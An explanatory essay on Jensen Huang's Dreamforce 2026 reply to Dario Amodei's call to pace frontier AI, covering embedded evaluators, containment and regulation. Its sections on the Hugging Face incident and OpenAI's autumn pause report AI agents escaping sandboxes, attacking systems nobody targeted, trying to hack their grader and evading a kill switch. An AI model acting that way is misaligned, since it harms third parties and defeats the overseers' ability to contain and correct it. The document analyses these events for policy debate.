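# Jensen Huang's "run as fast as you can" answer to Dario Amodei at Dreamforce 2026

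## What Amodei proposed and what Huang answered

On 15 September 2026, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, interviewed Dario Amodei and then Jensen Huang during the keynote at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use to train and run their models. Three days before the interviews, Amodei had published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Huang disagreed, arguing that safety is a problem for engineers, that a company that does not trust its product should not release it, and that new laws are unnecessary. The phrase "run as fast as you can" comes from coverage of Huang's interview.

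Some of the disagreement is about words. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier company is one that builds such models. Amodei uses *pacing* to mean deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier models improve, so that safety work can keep up. Huang has used the word more narrowly. In August, as Dina (2026) recalled in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, he said that AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. This is advice to a single company about its own product, and a company can follow it even if none of its competitors slow down.

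*Release* means making a model available to customers or the public. *Internal use* means a developer running its own model on real work before release, or without ever releasing it. AI companies have their models write code and help with research in-house, so a company can delay a release for months while the model does a good deal of work internally.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei published the essay on his personal website on 12 September. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had decided a few days earlier to leave the field, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. More than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government.

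Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he takes the harm of delay seriously. He weighs it against the risks of losing control over AI systems, of AI being used for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of serious economic disruption, all of which get worse when companies race each other to market. Since its founding, Anthropic's policy has been to build carefully and still succeed commercially, which would push its rivals to compete on safety. Amodei still believes in that policy but no longer thinks it is enough.

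Amodei argues that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He is not asking businesses to use less AI, and he adds that progress will still seem fast. He changed his mind because of two developments.

The first is the speed of AI progress. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it has become good at helping to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, each generation helps to build a better one. He says this is happening across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and he wants companies to pursue it very carefully, if at all.

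That inference holds only if AI speeds up safety research less than it speeds up everything else. Otherwise, faster progress would not widen the gap between the two. Amodei must think this is so, presumably because some safety research takes human time. People have to read the results, argue about them, and decide how far to trust a system that did part of the checking. This seems plausible, but it is a claim about how safety research works, so a reader can accept everything Amodei reports about the summer and still doubt it.

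The second development is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same *misalignment* (the gap between what the agents pursued and what their makers wanted) could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He didn't calculate that date, so it should be given only the weight of a worry. Regardless of the date, he wants every frontier company to behave as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. Anthropic had had similar, milder incidents of its own.

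Amodei accepts that in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so looking for dangerous tendencies in them was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He also wants that time for public debate about how society uses the technology.

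On Amodei's account, slowing down becomes worthwhile only when models are capable enough to be worth studying. By then they are also getting close to being dangerous, so the period when a slowdown would be useful starts late and may be short. He thinks that period has begun, which explains why he sounds so urgent in 2026 after seeing little sense in a pause in 2023.

#### The three steps

The plan has three steps. Amodei says companies and governments need not take them strictly in order, and some may be much harder than others.

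1. *Embedded evaluators.* An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. Each frontier company would take in a team of them, from a body such as METR, a research group that tests AI models. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to judge the alignment of finished models and of the training processes that produce them. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
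2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this is legally difficult, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, and Amodei says that it will need government support. One form such support could take is an *antitrust exemption*: legal permission for competitors to coordinate in a way that competition law might otherwise forbid.
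3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and would have to face the problem of verifying that the other side complies.

The slowing happens in the second and third steps. Embedded evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, but they make it possible to tell whether a company that has promised to slow down is doing so. Without them, such a promise would be worth little, since competitors cannot see into each other's training runs. Embedding evaluators is, however, the only step that Anthropic took on alone. The changes it committed to when the essay came out were therefore fairly modest. It would let outsiders in and put more effort into safety.

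Amodei wants the rest done jointly. His reason is that if the frontier companies slow down together, he argues, none of them loses its commercial position and the United States keeps its lead in AI. A company that slowed down alone would have no such assurance. The plan therefore depends heavily on agreements that did not exist in September. Amodei has since asked for more of the plan to be written into law. His follow-up essay of November, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, proposes principles for legislation that include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

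Dave Karpf, who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, thinks the evaluators will not work even as a check. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that requirement, he argues, somebody has to pay the evaluators. Karpf keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if the evaluators earn that much, the money will come from people with a deep stake in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth of it while working beside people with the same skills and data, they will eventually apply for a job there. He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company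 collapsed in scandal. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke.

Karpf is right about authority, and Amodei partly concedes the point, because he wants governments to impose embedded evaluators on Anthropic's competitors. Those evaluators would then have the legal force that Karpf says makes bank supervision work. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end its own arrangement whenever it wants. The worry about pay is harder to fix by law. A government could fund the evaluators, but it would still be competing for staff with companies that offer some engineers eight- or nine-figure packages.

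Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training and improving their models, but they would take adequate time between advances to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" in total, which gives companies no rule for how much time is adequate for a particular model. Replying that AI must not stop does not address his proposal, since he is not asking for a halt.

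### The keynote of 15 September

According to a Korean news report, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026), Huang and President Donald Trump held a surprise public phone call at another conference, the All-In Summit, on 14 September, before Huang spoke at Dreamforce. They both signalled that they opposed AI regulation.

Dreamforce opened the next day. ABC7 San Francisco reported in *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026) that more than 43,000 people attended the conference and about 12,000 were in the keynote audience. Benioff said 10,000 people were in the room and 10 million were watching online, according to Stanciuc's *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026).

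Amodei and Huang were each there to support a product launch. Amodei joined Benioff to discuss Claudeforce, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*. Albertson (2026), in *AI progress and responsibility*, describes the Anthropic launch as an extension of Salesforce's existing relationship with Claude. Huang was there for Koa, a model for reasoning over customer records, which Salesforce built using Nvidia's Nemotron. Nemotron is an open-weight platform, so other companies can download and adapt its trained models. For Koa, Salesforce drew on nearly 30 years' experience of running customer databases to create a large set of synthetic training data. Benioff raised AI risk with both men because the essay was three days old and the industry was talking about it.

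They did not debate each other. Benioff interviewed Amodei, and later in the keynote he interviewed Huang. Newtalk's *AI發展太快？* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency, has Amodei appearing first and Huang closing the show, and 정 likewise has them taking the stage in turn. Huang was replying to Benioff's question, and so to Amodei only at one remove, and on that running order Amodei had no turn in which to answer him. (Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also spoke with Benioff at Dreamforce that day.)

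#### Amodei and the brakes

Benioff asked Amodei for his view on "the state of the AI industry and pacing", and Amodei answered with an analogy to carmakers. In Stanciuc's account, he described a company that believes it has the best safety record when another carmaker has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes. According to Newtalk, he said the responsible company would leave the competitor alone and start by examining its own safety measures, being more open about them, and spending more on safety. It would then bring the industry together to set a higher standard. International coordination and rules would come last.

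He applied this to Anthropic. "Let's look at our own record", ABC7 San Francisco quotes him as saying, and he granted that Anthropic might not have had the big, high-profile incident but was surely not perfect. The carmaker with the bad brakes is fairly obviously OpenAI. He then turned to the rest of the industry and asked, as Kelly quotes him, "what can we do to set standards for everyone?"

This is the three-step plan in plainer terms. A company starts with itself, then turns to its industry, then to the world. In practice, the first step means embedding outside evaluators, since a company that inspects its own record has a motive to judge it favorably. Anthropic had promised three days earlier to let outsiders inspect its record. 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese account of the day, lists resident outside evaluators first among Amodei's proposals.

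The comparison leaves out the main thing, though, which is the case for pacing. When a car's brakes fail, the maker recalls the car and regulators may tighten the standard for brakes, but nobody proposes that carmakers improve their engines more slowly. The story is therefore a good argument for inspections and common standards, but hardly one for pacing. To make that argument, Amodei would have needed a car whose engine grew more powerful every few months, faster than anyone could redesign the brakes, which is roughly what the essay describes. A listener who knew only the brake story could have thought he wanted better safety practices and an industry code, and could have agreed with all of it without agreeing to slow anything down.

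Benioff also asked Amodei what had shocked him most. Amodei said it was the pace of progress, "not just of the technology but of the economic side of it". In Newtalk's version, the growth of AI companies, products and business uses had shocked him more than any gain in what the models can do. He estimated that if the technology stopped improving today, businesses would perhaps be getting 5 to 10 per cent of the value it already offers. 정 connects this with the point that pacing is not a halt, because the market can go on growing for a long time on what exists. The figure is a guess, and Amodei sells the technology and was on stage promoting a product. But if it is even roughly right, most businesses are far from making full use of the models they have, and slower progress at the frontier would do them little harm in the near term. It would do more harm to anyone waiting for something current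 models cannot do, such as the cures that Amodei's own essay begins with.

#### Huang's answer

Huang's part of the keynote was livelier. Albertson recounts that Huang, while walking through the audience, directed Benioff to follow him down the aisle, and Benioff said, "Jensen, we're all following you, bro."

Benioff asked Huang about the argument over the pace of AI research, its safety and the future of the models. According to Newtalk's Chinese translation, Huang said that safety is essential in many ways and is an engineering problem. He said the industry must build its test environments safely and test its products. 정 reports the same answer in Korean, along with the claim that companies do not have to choose between speed and safety. On this view, developers can manage the risks if their test environments are good enough.

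Huang's advice to a company whose tests go badly was that if you build something and "you're not confident in its functionality, capability or safety, then don't release it", ABC7 San Francisco reported. He called this "a very obvious thing to do".

Huang and Amodei agree that a company should hold back a product it does not trust, but they differ over what the rest of the industry should do. Huang would leave each company to decide whether to release its own product. Amodei wants limits on how fast capabilities improve, covering all the frontier companies at once, whether or not they release anything. According to 虎嗅网, Huang firmly opposed a collective slowdown and would have each unreliable system wait while the industry as a whole went on.

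Stanciuc quotes Huang as saying, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." According to 정, his reason was that the market already exerts controls, and 虎嗅网 adds that he also pointed to existing *product liability*, the legal duty of a maker or seller to pay for harm done by a defective product. Both mechanisms work by making a bad product expensive for the company that sells it. They are harder to apply to *externalities*, which are harms that fall on people other than those who caused them. A customer whose software fails can complain, sue or buy elsewhere, but a stranger whose computer is hijacked by an escaped AI agent never bought anything and may not find out whose agent it was.

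### "Run as fast as you can"

The phrase "run as fast as you can" is less well documented than the rest of Huang's answer. It appears in the summary line of Stanciuc's article for The Next Web, which puts Amodei's wish for the industry to check its own record next to Huang's later advice. The phrase follows a colon and has no quotation marks, so it may be a verbatim quotation or a trimmed one. ABC7 San Francisco quotes Huang on release at more length but does not include the phrase. The exact words around it and whom Huang meant by "you" are not established. The full keynote, which Salesforce has put on YouTube, would settle both.

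Huang probably gave his advice about release just before he said "run as fast as you can." In 虎嗅网's account, he first said that a company that really lacks confidence in a system should go back, fix it and not rush it out. He then gave the industry as a whole a line that the Chinese writer mocks as a salesman's extremism. If that is the line The Next Web reported, he meant something like full speed, except where you don't trust what you have built. That condition makes the phrase much less reckless than it looks alone, though each company still judges for itself whether the condition applies.

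"You" could mean the companies that develop AI or the businesses that buy it. The first reading fits Benioff's question, which was about the pace of AI research, and the Chinese account, which ties the closing line to the industry as a whole. The second fits the audience, which included many businesses that Salesforce hoped to sell to. In the same conversation, according to Netzwoche's *Salesforce-Benioff interviewt Nvidia-CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang predicted that every company would become an "agentic enterprise", one that runs much of its work through AI agents, and warned against falling behind.

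The best clue to whom Huang meant by "you" is his sentence about release. He said that companies "like you and I", and "all the companies here", should hold back a product they doubt. That includes Nvidia, Salesforce and everyone in the hall who builds a product or a service. If he meant the same "you" a moment later in "run as fast as you can", he was addressing developers and adopters together. That seems the most likely reading, though it rests on a neighbouring sentence rather than the phrase itself.

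Whether Huang was contradicting Amodei depends largely on whom he meant by "you". Amodei could have told a bank or a retailer to "run as fast as you can" in adopting AI. He had just told the same audience that businesses were getting perhaps a tenth of the value on offer, and he was there to help Salesforce sell them more. But as advice to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about building the next model, the phrase is the direct opposite of Amodei's essay. If "you" means everyone, the easy case for adopting current models quickly can seem to support developing new ones quickly, which is much harder to justify.

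Huang's opposition to a slowdown is documented apart from the Dreamforce phrase. His rejection of new laws is on record in English, and in a CBS interview later that week he was clearly saying that technology companies should go ahead with developing AI despite warnings from some of the industry's own leaders. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* used the words "as fast as we can" in its headline for that interview. That remark is easy to confuse with the one at Dreamforce, which has "you" instead of "we".

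## Building fast and releasing only when ready

In his CBS interview, Huang called for full speed regardless of what others do, and said the industry would not sell unfinished products. Dina points out that these are two different claims. A company can act on both by building quickly and waiting to sell until the product is ready. Huang thinks it can also do so safely. He made parts of this case at the All-In Summit, at Dreamforce the next day, and in a long interview with Ezra Klein, who hosts a New York Times podcast. The Klein interview came out on 23 September.

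### The engineering argument

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI is hardware and software that people make.
2. Making it safe is therefore an engineering problem.
3. Engineers have test environments and methods for checking what they build.
4. A company that has run its checks and is still unsure of its product should not release it.
5. Companies that work this way can be both fast and safe, so the choice between speed and safety is false and the industry need not slow down.

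Huang's starting point, as he described it to Klein, is that AI is a five-layer cake. As translated by 冷眸 (2026) in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, the layers are energy, chips, the data centers he calls AI factories, models, and, at the top, the applications people use. In this picture, a model is one component of a manufacturing industry. 董静 (2026), in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火*, adds that he described AI as software and algorithms with an objective but no will of their own. 冷眸 observes that Huang doesn't deny the risks but objects to mystifying them, and keeps steering the conversation toward verification, evaluation and *sandboxes*, which are computing environments where a program can run without affecting anything outside them.

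Huang made this point more briefly at Dreamforce. According to Darth Sahara's (2026) *«Нам не нужны новые законы»*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, he told companies that they already have the test environments, methods and market incentives they need. He said a company that doubts its product should pace itself until it is confident that the market will value what it releases, which is a narrower sense of pacing than Amodei's.

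Both sides agree that people make AI, but "engineering problem" can mean two things. It can mean that people will have to solve the problem by building and testing things, and Amodei could agree with that without contradicting his essay. It can also mean that engineers already know the solution and only have to apply it properly, as with an ordinary bridge. Huang's conclusion depends on the second meaning. If engineers don't yet know how to make a particular model safe, they need time to find out, which is what Amodei is asking for.

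There is some reason to doubt the stronger meaning. Engineers write the code that trains a model, but they don't write the behavior that results, and they learn about much of it by testing. OpenAI ran into this when it tried to do the kind of engineering Huang recommends. Two weeks after Dreamforce, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. But OpenAI says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own emergent complexity.

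Huang's remark that AI has no will of its own doesn't help much here, because software can go wrong with only an objective and a route to it that its makers failed to rule out. Huang seems to accept this. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Klein alignment means telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. That is a reasonable description of the task, and it shows why the task is hard, since the software's makers have to think of the routes to forbid before the software finds them.

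Huang gave his own company as an example of good engineering, saying that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, while most AI labs put 80 per cent into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip. The comparison is fair as a criticism of priorities but weaker as a promise of results. A chip designer can check a chip against a specification, but nobody has a specification for a general model that will answer almost any question and carry out long tasks on its own. Evaluators can only sample the model's behavior. More effort produces a better sample, which is useful, but it doesn't provide the assurance that a chip company gets.

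### Speed and safety together

Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one at both conferences. In the Chinese transcript of the All-In Summit that 龙玥 (2026) published in *黄仁勋发声*, he says that a company can innovate and execute quickly, and the United States can lead, while staying safe. He has given two reasons for this view over the years, and one is much better than the other.

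Huang's weaker reason depends on what counts as progress. In 董静's account, he told Klein that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, because safety, alignment and evaluation are part of advancing AI. By that standard, a company that spends three months checking a model is moving forward, and so is an industry that follows Amodei's plan. Amodei wants to slow *capabilities*, so if Huang counts safety work as speed, the two men could be using different words, running and pacing, for the same industry behavior.

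By Huang's own figures, a lab that took his advice seriously could end up putting less into capability than it does today. Suppose it now devotes 80 units to capability and 20 to evaluation. Huang told Klein that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold, which would bring it to 200 units. If evaluation then made up 80 per cent of the total, capability would get 50 units, over a third less than before. This is only an illustration, because Huang was speaking in round numbers, and effort and computing power aren't the same thing.

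The better reason is that safety needs good tools. "Safety requires technology," Huang said in an earlier conversation published by Goldman Sachs, when some people were calling for a pause on generative AI. He wanted AI to develop as fast as possible because advances would provide the means to understand it and make it safer. The write-up compares this to the modern passenger car. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) supports his argument. It predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. A weaker model would presumably be worse at that job.

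But according to the same document, meeting OpenAI's new security standards for research took substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. So OpenAI did have to choose between speed and safety in the summer of 2026. Huang could reply that the delays came from building the protections late, and that a company loses less time if it builds them in from the start. That is probably true of much of the delay, but it helps less when a company can't tell in advance how strong the protections must be.

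### Four stages, and who would restrain which

Splitting a model's life into four stages makes the argument easier to judge. During *training*, developers make the model more capable by adjusting it on data and practice tasks. During *testing*, they or outside assessors measure what it can do and how it behaves. The last two stages are *internal use* and *release*. The stages overlap, since developers test models during training, and a model in training may already be running code.

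| Stage | Huang's rule | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No limit | Joint limits on how fast capabilities grow; evaluators look at the training process |
| Testing | Each company builds safe test environments | Evaluators report incidents and help judge alignment |
| Internal use | No limit | Evaluators inside the company check that it keeps its safety commitments |
| Release | Hold the product back until confident in it | Adequate time to align and safeguard the model, which evaluators confirm |

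Huang's rule applies at release, when testing is used to decide whether a model is ready. Amodei's proposal applies to the growth of capability itself, so it would affect even a model that no customer ever sees. For example, a company could train a model far stronger than anything on the market, use it in-house for a year to write code and run experiments, and sell nothing. That company would comply with Huang's rule, but Amodei might find it the most worrying company in the industry.

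The idea that some models need restraint before anyone considers selling them is older than Amodei's essay. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also required safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Huang need not object to this policy, because OpenAI set it for itself without waiting for any competitor, but it goes further than the rule he gave at Dreamforce.

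### Hugging Face: harm during a test

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations and had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of their hacking ability. The models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

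Amodei's account makes the incident look worse than a leak. He says the agents worked as a collective, some sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader", the system scoring their performance. Kelly lists Meta among the companies that had similar trouble. In Anthropic's milder case, Axios reports, the models did not technically escape, because someone had accidentally given them internet access they should not have had at that stage of testing.

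This case is hard for Huang's rule because the harm came from a test. Holding back the product would not have prevented it, and Hugging Face could be harmed without being a customer. The rule also requires this kind of testing, since a company can't be confident about a model's hacking ability without measuring it, and OpenAI had turned down the safeguards to measure it properly. Testing a model before releasing it is good advice only if the testing is safe.

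Huang said at Dreamforce that the industry must build its test environments safely, and he told Klein that the incident revealed a containment problem as well as an alignment problem, and that testers have to isolate their agents properly. So it is fairer to read him as holding two rules, one about containing experiments and one about releasing products. The containment rule is hard to follow because how strong a sandbox has to be depends on how capable the model is, which is what the test is meant to find out. The cautious approach is to build the sandbox for a much stronger model than you expect, but that takes more money and time, and a company in a hurry will be tempted not to do it.

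### OpenAI's autumn pause

At the All-In Summit, Huang had been optimistic about these incidents. According to 龙玥's transcript, he mentioned four at one lab and a big one at another, and said the labs should find and fix the root cause of each. He was willing to bet that all of them were preventable and within the labs' control. He believed the four would not happen again because the labs now had much better sandboxes and monitoring.

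Six days later, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was still in training gained limited access to the internet from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI's monitoring detected the unusual behavior, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after a safety investigation and an upgrade of its protections. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had also failed.

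Huang had not ruled out this exact event, but he expected better engineering to prevent this kind of failure, and OpenAI had spent two months improving its engineering. Still, the monitoring worked, the access was limited, and OpenAI found a fault it could repair. An engineer might say that this is how systems get safer. I think the event supports both Huang's view that labs can find and fix such faults and Amodei's view that the fixes are lagging behind the models.

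OpenAI stopped training and evaluating an internal research model, so a rule that covered only releases would not have stopped this work. The company acted without a new law and without waiting for a competitor. In August, it had similarly announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. At Dreamforce, Sam Altman defended acting alone. According to 虎嗅网, he said it was dangerous for a company to talk of slowing down only if its rivals did.

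A company can therefore restrain its own training, at least for a couple of weeks. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and we can't infer much from eleven days about whether any company would give up that much time by itself. OpenAI doesn't seem to be counting on it. In the policy paper that summarized the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also calls for pacing through collective action among the labs, with governments changing the incentives.

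### Claude Mythos Preview: a company holds back

Huang's rule looks strongest in a case from Amodei's own company, Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

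On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This is very nearly what Huang recommends. The company had doubts, held the product back, worked on the safeguards and then released. The process took about two months and required no agreement from competitors.

But Anthropic already had a model seven months ahead of the trend when it restricted who could use it, and the restriction did not slow the next leap in ability, at Anthropic or anywhere else. It also could not bind another company that reached the same ability later. Five months after seeing a voluntary restriction work, Amodei still wrote that the industry needed more.

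### Recursive self-improvement inside the laboratory

Amodei's main reason for wanting more is recursive self-improvement, and Huang thinks the term makes something ordinary sound frightening. At the All-In Summit he described it as a bundle of sensible techniques. 龙玥's transcript and summary include these:

- In-context learning: a model picks up a method from examples in the text it receives.
- Skill accumulation and reflection: it keeps what worked and reviews its own attempts.
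- Reinforcement learning, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI systems write.
- Low-rank adaptation: engineers train a small addition to a model and leave the base model alone.

Later, engineers can retrain the base model on the experience it has built up. Huang said some people had "weaponized" the term to suggest a technology spiraling out of control. He argued that a company can do all this internally, but must evaluate and test a product and make sure nothing has regressed before releasing it. *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话* (林易, 2026) reports the same argument, that however a lab's models improve themselves in-house, the result must pass strict tests before it reaches the market.

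Huang is right that the parts of the loop are ordinary, but listing them doesn't address Amodei's worry, which is how fast the loop runs. Ordinary steps can still compound until they are hard to control, as interest on a debt can.

The tests before release also have a gap. A regression test checks that a new version still does properly what the old version did. It is good at catching lost abilities and the return of known faults, but much worse at catching behavior that no earlier version was capable of, the kind that matters most if each generation is a large step up. Klein pressed Huang on roughly this point. 冷眸 lists, among the challenges raised in the interview, whether recursive self-improvement takes AI into a stage that traditional software engineering can't cover.

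The more basic objection is that the danger may arise inside the laboratory, before there is a product to test. A model that helps build its successor needs access to code, computing power and perhaps the tests. If it is misaligned, it can use that access to do damage, or pass its faults on to a successor that looks fine at the final check. No one has shown that a model has corrupted its successor in this way, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the system grading them, so the worry about tests is plausible.

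In the same conversation at All-In, Huang said that every actual problem so far had come from the frontier labs, because they have the most computing power. He said a high-school student or a start-up doesn't have enough to cause much trouble. He advised labs to keep the technology in-house until it is ready for the public. But if the problems start in the labs, keeping a model there can't be the whole remedy.

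Huang's answer also conflicts somewhat with what he said about Amodei in June 2025. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he told reporters in Paris, according to Fortune (2025), arguing that safe development happens in the open. A lab that tests its models privately and announces that it is confident is doing something much like what he criticized. The conflict is smaller if outsiders can inspect the lab's work, and Huang told Klein that he supports third-party safety auditors. That position is quite close to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, though auditors who visit a lab differ from evaluators who work inside it.

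### Containment is engineering too

The best reply on Huang's behalf is that this is still an engineering problem. If the danger is in the lab, engineers can contain the experiment better and build a faster way to stop it. A company can do both this week, without an agreement among rivals or a treaty with China. Pacing, by contrast, would give a badly contained lab more time without making its sandbox any stronger.

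OpenAI's record supports much of this. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. By November it had a central system, the Control Room, that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure isn't directly comparable with the August times, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order. But if monitoring detects that a model has reached the live internet, the run now pauses automatically. 凤凰网 reports that the system doesn't depend on each research project having its own off switch, and that output from frontier research models stops even if the Control Room breaks down.

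OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes these changes and divides the protections among research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. These engineering measures cover the stages that Huang's release rule leaves out.

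OpenAI admits that even with several layers of isolation, it cannot guarantee that a more capable model won't get through. Unlike the chemicals in a plant, frontier models get better at escaping. Engineers have to improve containment at least as fast, and if they can't, the remaining option is to slow the models down. The reply is therefore a good one for as long as containment keeps up, though the events of 20 September suggest that the margin was thin.

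Huang's answer for a lab that can't control its systems is harsher than anything in Amodei's plan. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) quotes him telling Klein that if a lab said "there is no way to contain our experiments", then "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". He thought that scenario unlikely. At All-In he had said that if the labs ever reported that they didn't understand what had happened and needed society's help, the right response would be to send in engineers.

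OpenAI's admission falls somewhere between the two. It has said that it can't guarantee containment, but not that containment is impossible. Huang hasn't said who he means by "we", or how many escapes, or how serious an escape, would be enough to close a lab.

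## Whether markets and existing laws are enough

Huang told the Dreamforce audience that AI needs no new laws, but only someone with the power to shut down a laboratory can do so. If he is right, either someone already has that power or market pressure makes it unnecessary.

Huang expects customers and product liability to push companies to make AI safe. *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法* (鲍奕龙, 2026) reports that he told Benioff the market forces have been there all along, so companies can be left to decide when to release their products. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a similar argument that day, writing that AI labs have a natural incentive to make safe AI, according to *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026).

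### Which new laws Huang opposes

Huang's claim that "we don't need any new laws" is broader than what he has said elsewhere. In December 2025 he attacked the growing patchwork of state AI laws and warned that 50 sets of rules would bring the industry to a halt, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. In June 2026 he told the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*). Eight days after Dreamforce, he told Klein that the federal road-safety agency should fill any gap in the rules for robotaxis. In 凤凰网's Chinese version of the interview, he says he would "absolutely" add more regulation there.

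Huang seems to accept rules for particular uses of AI, such as driving, and to object to rules for general models. A decent argument for this is that a regulator can specify what a safe taxi does, but no such specification exists for a general model. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not doing a job that has a regulator. Huang's June remark about safety standards is harder to reconcile with this position. He may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may have meant standards that the industry writes for itself.

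### The law in September 2026

The United States had no general federal statute on the safety of frontier models. It did have laws that apply to every company, such as the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. It also had a federal law against computer hacking, but that law covers people who break in intentionally, so it is hard to apply to agents whose makers never told them to attack anyone. 鲍奕龙 reports that in June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and set up a clearinghouse to fix software flaws that frontier models find.

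The government could also act forcefully. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic that summer to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. Huang could point to the order as proof that officials already have strong powers, but it is a poor example of their use, because neither the company nor the public could tell what standard the models had failed.

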